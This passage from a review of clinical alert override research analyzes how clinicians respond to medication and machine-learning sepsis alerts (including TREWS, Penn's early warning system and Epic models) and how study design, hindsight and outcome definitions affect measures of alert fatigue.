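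Most of the 88 responses classed as "justifiable overrides" at Vanderbilt were acceptable changes of treatment after a needless alert, rather than overrides. Clinicians changed or stopped the drug after 77 of the 96 alerts that reviewers thought should not have fired.

The Seoul figures come from Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*. They reviewed noninterruptive medication alerts in an emergency department, 200 logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. They found that 7.3% of the alerts were appropriate and 6% drew an inappropriate response. The team deliberately chose 20 different alerts that physicians often overrode, so the 7.3% doesn't describe the whole system. Agreement between reviewers was again modest, with kappas of 0.47 for the alert and 0.28 for the response.

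Reading the charts also raised the override count from 200 to 355. Physicians had often deleted an order after an alert and then entered the same order again within 48 hours, and the team counted these cases as overrides. At least 155 of the 182 "accepted" alerts had therefore been overridden.

When an alert deserved action, reviewers judged that Vanderbilt clinicians responded appropriately 81% of the time (317 of 391), compared with 46% for Seoul physicians (13 of 28). Because so few Seoul alerts deserved action, the true figure there could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. Across all alerts, reviewers judged 92% of responses appropriate in Seoul and 83% at Vanderbilt. The Seoul total is high mainly because nearly all of the alerts there were safe to ignore.

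### Rates of appropriate overrides

Most studies review only overrides. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues (2014), clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 medication alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. In 2018, Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians at a 793-bed teaching hospital had overridden 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years, and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. Poly and colleagues give the hospital's override rate as 46.2%, but the 73.3% covers only those three types of alert.

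The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate differs most between types of alert. The table shows these shares, many of them from the review by Poly and colleagues. The two intensive care columns come from one Boston hospital, before and after it replaced its own record system with a commercial one.

| Alert type | Outpatients (Nanji 2014) | Inpatients (Nanji 2018) | Intensive care, old system | Intensive care, new system | Riyadh |
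|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 94% | 83% | 62% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | – | – | 86% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26% | 57% | 14% | – |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2% | 27% | 87.5% | – |

Reviewers usually judge allergy overrides appropriate because many recorded allergies are mild or out of date, or the patient has since taken the drug safely. In a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings summarized by AHRQ PSNet (2019), reviewers judged over 96% of overrides appropriate. The rate was much lower in Riyadh, at 62% for existing allergy alerts and 43% for "new drug allergy" alerts.

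In the kidney row, the rate of appropriate overrides rose from 27% to 87.5% after the Boston hospital replaced its carefully tailored alerts with a commercial system. The new system added warnings about electrolytes such as potassium, which made up half of the kidney overrides. Most of these warnings were clinically insignificant, so clinicians were right to override them. A hospital can therefore raise its rate of appropriate overrides by adding useless alerts.

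Poly and colleagues report an overall rate of appropriate overrides of 29.4% to 100%, but their ranges by alert type need checking against their table. They give 27% as the lowest rate for kidney alerts, although the table includes Nanji's 12%. Their lowest rate for allergy alerts, 63.4%, is listed in the table as an override rate. They also write that all 23 studies assessed appropriateness, but the table has a figure for only 15.

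### Harm after inappropriate overrides

If reviewers' judgments are sound, patients should come to more harm after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. The main evidence comes from the Boston hospital's six adult intensive care units, where the Wong team followed 2,448 overrides of dose, allergy, interaction, age and kidney alerts from July 2016 to April 2017. Two pharmacists judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Other reviewers, who didn't know the pharmacists' judgments, looked for possible or definite injuries from the drug. They found 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, about a sixfold difference.

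The total of 56 injuries fits those rates only if the rates refer to overrides after which the patient received the drug. In that case, roughly 40 of the 56 injuries still followed appropriate overrides, because there were so many more appropriate overrides than inappropriate ones.

The method may also have produced part of the sixfold difference. Most of the serious events were cases of prolonged QTc, a heart-tracing measurement that signals a risk of dangerous rhythms when it is high. The team counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an injury, and their criteria for an appropriate override included the patient's QTc beforehand. A patient who started at 490 would be more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to cross 500 later, regardless of the drug's effect. The one life-threatening event was in a patient whose QTc was already 535 on admission.

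The companion study of high-dose alerts in the same units offers less support than its headline result suggests. Wong and colleagues reviewed 1,418 overrides, judged 88.8% appropriate, and reported 5.0 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. The 5.0 comes from one injury among the 20 inappropriate orders that reached a patient. Even if harm were equally common in both groups, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one injury among those 20. The other 139 inappropriate orders never reached the patient, perhaps because a pharmacist or nurse caught them. When every override is counted, the rate is 0.6 per 100 for inappropriate overrides and 0.8 per 100 for appropriate ones.

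Harm is also rare, so a study needs many overrides to measure it. An earlier intensive care study, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), covered more than 47,000 overrides and identified seven injuries.

### Why a good result can hide fatigue

McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that most studies have evaluated only overrides, leaving accepted alerts unreviewed. This omission matters more for fatigue than for most other questions. In the earlier example, clinicians A and B each overrode 848 of 1,000 sepsis alerts, 120 of which were true, but clinician A examined her patients while clinician B acted at random.

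| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of false alerts | 836 | 746 |
| Overrides of true alerts | 12 | 102 |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 98.6% | 88.0% |
| True alerts acted on | 90% | 15% |

If reviewers count every override of a false alert as appropriate, clinician B scores 88%, about the same as the intensive care physicians in the high-dose study. A clinician who never opened an alert would also score 88%, because 88% of the alerts are false. The difference between A and B is obvious only in the last row, which requires reviewing accepted alerts too.

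Overrides can be mostly inappropriate even when clinicians accept nearly every alert. In the larger intensive care study, prescribers overrode age-related alerts least often, at 2.3%, but reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides they examined inappropriate, the highest proportion for any type of alert.

Cho and colleagues' comparison of prescribers has the same weakness. The most frequent overriders overrode 95% of their alerts, and the other prescribers overrode 79%. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the frequent overriders' overrides appropriate and 31.6% of the others'. These similar percentages suggest that the frequent overriders were no less careful, even though they made about 68 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, compared with 54 for the others.

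### Hindsight, missing reasons and local rules

Reviewers know how a case turned out, which the clinician could not have known when the alert fired. At Vanderbilt, one of the most common reasons for calling an alert inappropriate, given for 31 of the 96 inappropriate alerts, was that the kidney injury had been transient. A physician looking at a rising blood test result at noon can't know that it will fall again by the next day. In hindsight, her override would look wise even if she had ignored the alert without reading it, and a reasonable override could look careless if the patient came to harm.

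Only 23% of the overrides in the high-dose study included a reason. The Vanderbilt reviewers could see orders and laboratory results, but often could not tell why a physician had chosen a drug or whether the patient had tolerated it before. They had to make assumptions, which McCoy reports frequently led to disagreement.

The reason a clinician gives for an override may describe something they have yet to do. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) examined ten sites, which offered clinicians between three and 100 reasons to choose from. Three categories accounted for 78% of overrides: the clinician would monitor or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Choosing "will monitor" doesn't order a blood test, so a reviewer who accepts that reason at face value will count the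 override as appropriate even if nobody ever checks the patient. The reviewer should also check whether the monitoring took place.

Criteria also vary between teams, even for the same alerts. Cho and colleagues judged 29.4% of kidney-drug overrides appropriate, while Nanji and colleagues judged 12% appropriate in what appear to be the same clinics over the same three years. Nanji was also one of Cho's reviewers. The Cho sample came only from prescribers with many alerts, which may explain part of the gap, and the step-by-step criteria may also contribute.

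Studies also differ in what they call an "appropriate" alert. Reviewers in Riyadh called an alert appropriately displayed if it fired according to its own rules, and 80% of alerts met that standard. Reviewers in Seoul required an alert to suit the patient's condition and help the physician, and 7.3% met that standard. The reviewers' profession probably matters too. McCoy suggests that a kidney specialist may regard every kidney alert as important, while a surgeon might find the same alerts a nuisance.

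### Other explanations for an inappropriate override

Even an inappropriate override isn't proof of fatigue, because a clinician can read an alert with full attention and still get it wrong.

Inappropriate responses may come from missing knowledge rather than fatigue. Ray and colleagues expect fatigue to affect all types of alert about equally, but at Vanderbilt the inappropriate responses were concentrated in particular drugs. Compared with alerts about blood thinners, the odds of an inappropriate response were over three times as high for antiviral drugs and nearly 12 times as high for the painkiller meperidine, although the second estimate is very imprecise. The odds were lower on the infectious disease service than in surgery. This pattern seems to fit uneven knowledge of particular drugs, or disagreement with the specialists about how to use them, better than it fits fatigue. In Cho's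 outpatient study, prescribers may not have known that a patient had kidney disease. In one network that the study cites, only 4.7% of patients with poor kidney function had it on their problem list.

Poor design can also produce overrides that look negligent. Al Wahsh and colleagues describe a Mayo Clinic alert that asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It fired on diagnoses such as depression from the patient's long-term problem list, instead of the reason for admission, and nurses couldn't order the assessment from the alert. A nurse might close it intending to place the order elsewhere, then be interrupted. A reviewer would find an at-risk patient with no assessment, but a button in the alert for ordering one might have prevented the omission.

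The cases most suggestive of alert fatigue in these studies are 15 overrides of high-dose warnings in which the dose seems to have been a typing error, such as an extra zero at the end. The physicians probably didn't take in the warnings, since someone who understood one would be unlikely to keep the extra zero. These cases made up only about 1% of the overrides, though, and a physician can miss a single alert because of haste or distraction as easily as because of long exposure to useless warnings.

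Park and colleagues attribute their physicians' non-adherence to habitual overriding because they found 15 inappropriate responses to good alerts and eight to bad ones. Those counts don't show whether habit or something else was the cause. A decline in the same physicians' ability to tell good alerts from bad ones would be better evidence, especially if their inappropriate overrides rose along with their workload scores.

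### Reviewing responses to predictive alerts

Drug-safety criteria work fairly well because a rule settles many cases. Cho's reviewers, for example, could compare a patient's kidney function with the limit for metformin. Sepsis alerts seldom come with such a rule. Suppose a model gives a man a 12% chance of sepsis, and his nurse finds him comfortable, with a pulse of 104 and a normal temperature. One reviewer might expect blood cultures and another a second set of vital signs in an hour, and both could defend their choice. Criteria for sepsis alerts would have to list every acceptable response and its deadline. McCoy's reviewers treated an alert as urgent if it needed a response within 48 hours, which would be far too long for sepsis.

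Reviewers also need to decide what makes a predictive alert appropriate. They could ask whether the patient went on to develop sepsis, or whether the patient's risk at the time justified checking for it. The answers often differ, because with a PPV of 12%, most of the patients worth checking will turn out not to have sepsis. Reviewers must also decide how to count correct alerts that add nothing. These may be common, since the clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed rarely found that sepsis alerts were accurate or gave them new information.

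A patient's later course is a poor guide to whether an alert was right, because treatment can change it. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a model on records of past hospital stays, so no clinician saw its alerts. The model would have sent an alert in 3,532 stays. Within 48 hours of the first alert, 13.2% of those patients had received antibiotics or similar drugs of the kind used for sepsis, and 6.9% had developed sepsis. If a patient received the drugs and never became septic, a reviewer can't tell from the chart whether the alert was right. The same problem affects the outcome labels in studies that link clinicians' responses to patient outcomes.

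Reviewers can more easily check whether the alert reached the right patient. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* reports a trial in which primary care clinicians acted on 11% of alerts that offered help with diagnosis and treatment. Reviewers read 1,355 patients' charts and found that 46% either had no confirmed primary headache disorder, such as migraine, or were already seeing a neurologist. Many of the overrides were therefore correct, but the other 54% of patients were apparently suitable, and most alerts about them must also have led to no recorded action. The chart review couldn't show whether those clinicians were tired of the alert, short of time or already treating the headaches in another way.

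A team reviewing sepsis alerts could limit hindsight bias by showing reviewers the chart in stages. Reviewers would first see only what staff had entered by the minute the alert fired, and write down which responses they would consider appropriate. They would then see what the clinician did, and learn the patient's outcome only after judging that response. The team would need to select the first-stage data by the time staff entered it, since a nurse may not enter 2:00 vital signs until 4:00. A physician who examines the patient at 2:15 may not write a note until 6:00, but reviewers should still see that note in the second stage. Otherwise, they will conclude that nobody went to the bedside.

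At least one reviewer should be a nurse, who will know what a colleague can reasonably do with six other patients waiting. Reviewers also need a "can't decide" option, which Park's reviewers used for 1.6% of responses to drug alerts. The share would probably be much higher for sepsis alerts, and the team should report it separately instead of counting those cases as appropriate or inappropriate overrides.

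## Linking responses to predictive alerts with patient outcomes

If a hospital records how clinicians responded to each alert and later identifies which patients had sepsis, analysts can compare responses with outcomes for every alert, including accepted ones. Chart reviewers judge only a sample of responses, usually overrides, and they often disagree. The most detailed example of linking responses with outcomes is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins uses in five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C. area.

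### How clinicians answered TREWS alerts

TREWS puts an icon in the clinician's patient list and doesn't interrupt other work. Clicking the icon opens a page with the findings behind the alert, the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and the status of any sepsis treatment. The page asks a physician or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) whether the patient has sepsis now. A yes confirms the alert and a no dismisses it, but answering is optional. Nurses can screen an alert first and pass it on.

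With TREWS, an analyst can usually distinguish clinicians who considered an alert and disagreed with it from those who never looked at it, which most alert logs don't allow. However, some clinicians may have seen the icon and treated the patient without opening the page.

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analyzed clinicians' responses to TREWS alerts from April 2018 to March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and sent alerts in 31,591 of them. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and 71% of those about patients whom the researchers later identified as having sepsis. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 has the same main figures. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which reports interviews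 with clinicians at one of the hospitals, repeats most of them.

Henry and colleagues report that clinicians using earlier decision-support systems typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. TREWS's higher rate may be partly due to how few alerts it sent. Allowing for each hospital's start date, it averaged about 13 alerts per hospital per day. The 28,243 evaluations came from 1,965 clinicians, or about 14 each over the whole study. That is too few for TREWS alone to have fatigued many of them, although they also received other kinds of alert.

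### Discrimination in the TREWS counts

We calculated the rates and d′ values below from the counts reported by Henry and colleagues, who did not calculate how well clinicians separated sepsis alerts from the rest.

| | Sepsis later identified | No sepsis identified | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
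| Never evaluated | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |

Leaving out the alerts that nobody evaluated, and treating confirmation as the response:

H = 5,388 ÷ 7,603 = 0.71

F = 5,256 ÷ 20,640 = 0.25

d′ = 0.55 − (−0.66) = 1.21

The criterion, c, is 0.06, so clinicians leaned very slightly toward dismissing alerts. Counting unevaluated alerts as not confirmed hardly changes d′, which becomes 1.20, but raises c to 0.16.

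Clinicians dismissed 29% of the alerts they evaluated about patients with sepsis. They dismissed 62% of all the alerts they evaluated, which is fewer than a clinician with perfect knowledge would have dismissed, since 73% were about patients without identified sepsis. A manager looking only at the override rate would therefore have seen no sign of fatigue, and might even have thought the staff too willing to agree. Chart reviewers who looked only at dismissals would also have been reassured, because 87% were for patients without identified sepsis, although that figure would have been 73% if clinicians had dismissed alerts at random.

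A d′ of 1.21 is well above chance but far below the 2.93 of the invented clinician A. It doesn't describe a typical clinician. Emergency clinicians confirmed alerts more readily than others, and if their alerts were also more often true, combining their responses with those of ward clinicians would make d′ look higher than it is in either group. Differences in caution between clinicians who see similar patients would tend to make it look lower. The average clinician evaluated only about four alerts about septic patients, too few to calculate a useful d′ for each person.

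The counts also show how discrimination varied with the time clinicians took to answer.

| Time from alert to evaluation | Sepsis alerts confirmed | Other alerts confirmed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 73% | 24% | 1.30 |
| 1 to 3 hours | 72% | 27% | 1.18 |
| 3 to 6 hours | 68% | 25% | 1.13 |
| Over 6 hours | 63% | 28% | 0.91 |

The fall from 1.30 to 0.91 is too large to be due to chance. Tired clinicians might both answer late and judge less well. But clinicians may also have answered the obvious cases first, so that the later alerts were harder for anyone to judge.

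A dismissal also doesn't necessarily mean that the physician has ruled out sepsis. Physicians respond to the page by saying whether the patient has sepsis now, so one who puts the probability at 30% can reasonably answer no and still order a lactate test. If sepsis develops two days later, that answer will be counted as a miss.

### Which sepsis alerts clinicians left or dismissed

Henry and colleagues looked for factors that predicted two kinds of failure. The first was not evaluating a sepsis alert within three hours. They studied 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Clinicians evaluated 3,035 of these alerts (80%) within three hours.

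The second was dismissing a sepsis alert. Here the researchers kept only alerts that clinicians had evaluated within three hours, and required at least four days of antibiotics (or antibiotics until the patient died, entered hospice or moved to another acute hospital). Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these 2,463 alerts, again 29%.

The table gives adjusted risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1.20 means the response was 20% more likely when the factor was present.

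| Factor | Evaluated within three hours | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Many alerts on the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| Many admissions in the past three hours | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 0.98 (0.86–1.12) |
| Key sepsis signs absent | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 1.28 (1.06–1.45) |
| High acute severity | 0.97 (0.94–1.01) | 1.46 (1.28–1.66) |
| Patient over 70 | 1.06 (1.03–1.10) | 0.69 (0.60–0.75) |
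| Alert between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.12 (0.99–1.28) |
| Alert between 3 and 11 p.m. | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |
| Alert between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | 1.01 (0.97–1.04) | 1.19 (1.07–1.36) |
| Emergency department clinician | 1.22 (1.14–1.32) | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |
| Clinician evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19–1.26) | 0.66 (0.56–0.73) |

The effect of alert volume looks most like fatigue. If clinicians evaluated 80% of sepsis alerts in time when there had been few recent alerts, a ratio of 0.94 would mean they evaluated about 75% in time when there had been many. The number of new admissions made no difference, which is evidence against general busyness as the explanation, but admissions are a rough measure of workload. A unit with many sepsis alerts may have several very sick patients, and a physician treating one of them may be right to leave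 another patient's icon for later. The researchers also counted alerts by unit, so they don't know how many each clinician had seen.

Clinicians with recent TREWS experience were more likely to respond to alerts and less likely to dismiss them, the opposite of what desensitization should produce. This is weak evidence against desensitization, because clinicians who had recently answered an alert were probably more inclined to answer alerts in the first place.

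The absence of key signs points more toward judgment. These patients had at most one of three findings before the alert: a raised lactate, an abnormal white cell count or an abnormal temperature. Clinicians evaluated these alerts as promptly as others but dismissed them more often. They seem to have reviewed the patient's data and found the evidence for sepsis unconvincing. Their conclusion was wrong for these patients, but it would have been correct for many others with the same findings.

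High severity probably works in a similar way, since a very sick patient often has another illness that could explain the abnormal results. This is the more worrying pattern because these patients need treatment sooner. Training in how other illnesses can mask sepsis might help, but sending fewer alerts probably wouldn't.

The evening and night results are harder to interpret. The three shifts cover the whole day, so clinicians can't have been more likely to dismiss alerts in every shift than in the rest of the day. The adjusted ratios are more useful when compared with each other, and the gap between 1.12 by day and 1.20 in the evening is small. Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians with heavy evening workloads may find it quicker to dismiss an alert than to confirm it and complete the documentation. Tiredness late in a shift could also lead to more dismissals.

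The analysis of dismissals covers only patients with sepsis, so it can show changes in the hit rate but not in the false-alarm rate. It therefore can't show whether evening clinicians were more cautious about confirming alerts or worse at judging them. The lack of any link between alert volume and dismissal also doesn't prove that judgment stayed as good on busy days, since clinicians who confirmed every alert without looking would miss no sepsis. The hospitals have the data to check this, because clinicians also evaluated over 20,000 alerts about patients without identified sepsis.

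### When clinicians' decisions create the outcome

All of these rates depend on which patients are counted as having sepsis, and that depends partly on clinicians' own decisions. Henry and colleagues identified sepsis by looking for acute organ dysfunction within 48 hours of orders that suggested a suspected infection, and they tried to exclude organ dysfunction caused by other illnesses. A patient for whom nobody ordered cultures or antibiotics would be unlikely to count as septic.

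This circularity can make clinicians look skilled even when they respond to alerts at random. Suppose they confirm 380 of 1,000 alerts at random, then order cultures and antibiotics for most of the patients they confirmed and few of those they dismissed. If half of the confirmed patients and one in eight of the dismissed ones then meet the sepsis definition, 268 patients count as septic. The clinicians would have a hit rate of 71%, a false-alarm rate of 26% and a d′ of about 1.2, which are almost exactly the TREWS results.

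The staff at Johns Hopkins were surely not guessing. If someone dismissed a septic patient's alert, the patient would often get sicker until a colleague ordered treatment, and would then count as a miss. But we can't tell from the counts how much of the d′ of 1.21 comes from skill and how much from the definition.

The four-day antibiotic rule in the dismissal analysis is a partial remedy. Physicians often start antibiotics as a precaution and stop them when tests come back negative, so a patient who stays on them for four days is more likely to have had an infection. The hit rate was still 71% under this rule, which is reassuring. However, the rule leaves out septic patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed and who never received treatment, and these cases would be the worst failures and the most relevant to fatigue.

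The same circularity can make a model look better than it is. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first Epic model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study took each patient's highest score over three periods. The last period ended when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, a sign that they were already testing for or treating sepsis.

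| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model had less data early in a stay, which may explain some of the decline. Even so, an AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives 87%, 63% and 53% as the shares of cases the model identified, but these appear to be AUCs from this study. The 53% matches the AUC of 0.53 for scores calculated before clinicians ordered a blood culture.

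The model behind TREWS doesn't use antibiotic orders, and the overall counts include patients who already had them. Confirming an alert about one of these patients is weak evidence of a clinician's attention. Henry and colleagues excluded these patients from their analyses of timing and missed alerts. Only 3,775 of the 8,033 sepsis alerts met their criteria for an alert that could have changed care.

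*Human–machine teaming* adds that TREWS learns from clinicians' behavior over time. If staff began dismissing alerts because they were tired, those dismissals might affect which patients set off later alerts. An analyst comparing discrimination between years would then be measuring changes in the alert as well as changes in the responses.

### Faster antibiotics and fewer deaths

Patients fared better when clinicians confirmed the alert promptly. After adjustment for the factors in the table above, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order among the 3,775 patients was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. A timely evaluation of either kind was associated with a reduction of 1.12 hours.

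The signs that persuade a physician to confirm sepsis also persuade her to prescribe antibiotics, so the 1.85 hours can't simply be read as the delay caused by ignoring an alert. Suppose there are 100 obvious cases, which get antibiotics after one hour however clinicians respond to the alert, and 100 subtle ones, which get them after four. Clinicians confirm 90 of the obvious cases and 40 of the subtle ones. The average time to antibiotics is then 1.9 hours in confirmed cases and 3.6 hours in the rest, even though the response to the alert had no effect on treatment.

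Average for confirmed alerts = (90 × 1 + 40 × 4) ÷ 130 = 1.9 hours

Average for the rest = (10 × 1 + 60 × 4) ÷ 70 = 3.6 hours

Confirming an alert is associated with a time reduction of about 1.7 hours, although neither the alert nor the clinician's response changed anyone's treatment. Henry and colleagues adjusted for age, severity, symptoms and other recorded factors, which reduced their estimate only from 1.90 to 1.85 hours. They could not adjust for what physicians noticed at the bedside but did not record.

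*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams and colleagues, 2022), also about TREWS, made the same comparison for deaths, in 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) for patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter hospital stays.

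*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, correctly lists this study as a cohort study. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a trial, but nobody assigned patients or clinicians to groups. Every patient in the main comparison had an alert, so the difference in mortality can't show how many would have died without TREWS. The difference could mean that slow responses led to more deaths. It could also reflect severity, because clinicians were 46% more likely to dismiss sepsis alerts about severely ill patients, who are also more likely to die. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity too, but a severity score built from hospital records is unlikely to capture everything that makes a case both confusing and dangerous.

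Even if slow responses caused deaths, that wouldn't show that fatigue caused the slow responses. The alerts that weren't confirmed promptly include some that nobody opened, some that a physician considered and rejected, and some that someone confirmed after four hours. Comparing outcomes separately for each of these groups would be more useful, especially on days with many alerts.

Some of the researchers also stand to gain from good results. Henry, Suchi Saria (a senior author of the adoption study) and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to revenue under a license agreement with Bayesian Health. Saria founded the company, and she and the university hold equity in it. The university reviewed and approved the arrangement. Others can recalculate some of the results from the published counts, but a replication by a team without a stake in TREWS would be useful.

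### What clinicians at Penn did with their alert

The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals had a very different experience with a machine learning sepsis alert called Early Warning System 2.0. Two studies from 2019 examined it, one using clinicians' answers to questions about individual alerts and the other using patient outcomes.

In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff within six hours of each alert over six weeks, starting five months after the system's launch. Nurses completed a survey for 50% of the 362 alerts, and physicians or advanced practice providers did so for 30%.

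| Answer within six hours of the alert | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis at the time | 13% | 40% |
| Found something new after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Alert did not change their view of the risk | 55% | 62% |
| Alert changed management | 30% | 9% |
| Alert was helpful | 42% | 16% |

*Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, an early account of the survey, adds that clinicians who found alerts unhelpful complained of irrelevant findings and abnormalities they already knew about. These clinicians had read the alert and could explain what was wrong with it, which one would not expect of people too fatigued to pay attention. However, the most fatigued clinicians may not have answered the survey, which providers left blank for 70% of alerts.

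Penn's previous, simpler alert had met similar skepticism. Chen, summarizing a 2015 survey by Guidi and colleagues, reports that clinicians did not think it benefited patients even though it led to some clinical action. The clinicians had judged most of the patients stable. An alert about a stable patient may still be right if it comes early enough, but the clinician can do little at the time except watch. In *Tempo*, Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025) describe a sepsis alert, apparently this one, that its developers rebuilt to predict further ahead after it proved largely redundant with clinical judgment.

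The second 2019 study, *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues, 2019), could check whether care had changed because it ran the new model silently for nearly six months before showing anyone its alerts. It then compared 1,540 patients who would have triggered an alert in the silent period with 2,137 who triggered one in the next eight months.

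Staff were supposed to assess the patient at the bedside after an alert, but no treatment was required. Lactate testing and intravenous fluids increased slightly. The median time to broad-spectrum antibiotics was 9 hours 47 minutes with the alert and 11 hours 12 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Deaths did not change significantly. Patients who went to intensive care got there sooner, mainly those whose clinicians had not appeared to suspect sepsis beforehand. Their median time to transfer fell from 24 hours to 8 hours.

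These results fit the survey, in which few providers said the alert had changed what they did. They also suggest that clinicians did not ignore every alert, since the alerts seem to have made some difference where staff had not yet suspected sepsis. For the 27% of patients in whom staff already seemed to suspect sepsis, a lack of new antibiotics may mean that treatment was under way. But Giannini and colleagues did not record who opened or dismissed each alert, so they can't tell whether the other patients went without antibiotics because a clinician examined them or because nobody did.

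Circularity is also a problem in this study. Its definition of severe sepsis required a high lactate and a positive culture, and clinicians have to order both tests. Because the alert increased lactate testing, it could have raised the number of patients who met the definition even if no more patients became ill.

### Outcomes without responses

Studies published in 2026 that evaluated deployed models report better patient outcomes but less about what clinicians did with the alerts. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* studied Epic's sepsis model in one health system. The researchers trained statistical models on 86,884 hospital stays from before clinicians could see the alerts, and used these models to predict outcomes for 14,254 later stays if there had been no alerts. Mortality was 1.21%, against a predicted 1.82%, and antibiotic use was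 43.5%, against a predicted 47.0%.

The study's figures don't show whether clinicians acted on the alerts. The fall in antibiotic use is a little surprising if the alerts saved lives by prompting earlier treatment, although better targeting could explain it. The two periods may also have covered different kinds of patients. There were about 195 stays a day before the launch and 111 a day afterwards, a drop that the alerts can't have caused.

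Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts general decline, among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. Alerts for the highest-risk patients went straight to rapid response teams, the critical care staff who respond to emergencies at the bedside. After the launch, these teams were called in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The hospitals trained their staff at the same time, and the researchers credit the whole program for the improvement. The rise in calls is good evidence that staff changed their behavior, but we can't tell from it what happened in the other 62.5% of stays, where the team may have checked the chart and decided not to come.

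| Study | Answers to individual alerts | Care given | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | Confirmed, dismissed or not evaluated | Time to antibiotics | None |
| Adams and colleagues | Confirmed within three hours or not | – | Deaths, organ failure, length of stay |
| Ginestra and colleagues | Survey answers | Changes that clinicians reported | None |
| Giannini and colleagues | None | Tests, fluids, antibiotics, transfers | Deaths, severe sepsis |
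| *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* | None | Antibiotic use | Deaths, long stays |
| Rutgers Health | None | Rapid response calls, transfers | Deaths |

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, an earlier study of the same index, avoided the problem of clinicians choosing which alerts to act on by comparing patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be nearly alike except for the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert and the teamwork built around it. The estimate includes patients whose alerts went unanswered, so it measures the effect of the whole program, including any reduction caused by alert fatigue.

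Rapid response calls are difficult to interpret as an outcome. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the study of 9,938 patients, reported that the alerts were associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. Fewer calls therefore counted as success in that study, while in the 11 hospitals more calls were a sign that the program was working. Both interpretations are defensible, because good early care can prevent an emergency and a good alert can prompt staff to call for help with one. But if a ward's nurses became too tired to call the team, its combined outcome would also improve, unless enough patients went on to need intensive care or have a cardiac arrest. The index has the same weakness because the events it predicts include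 rapid response calls and intensive care transfers, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians. If staff stopped calling for help, some of the index's correct alerts would appear false.

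## Studies that vary exposure to alerts

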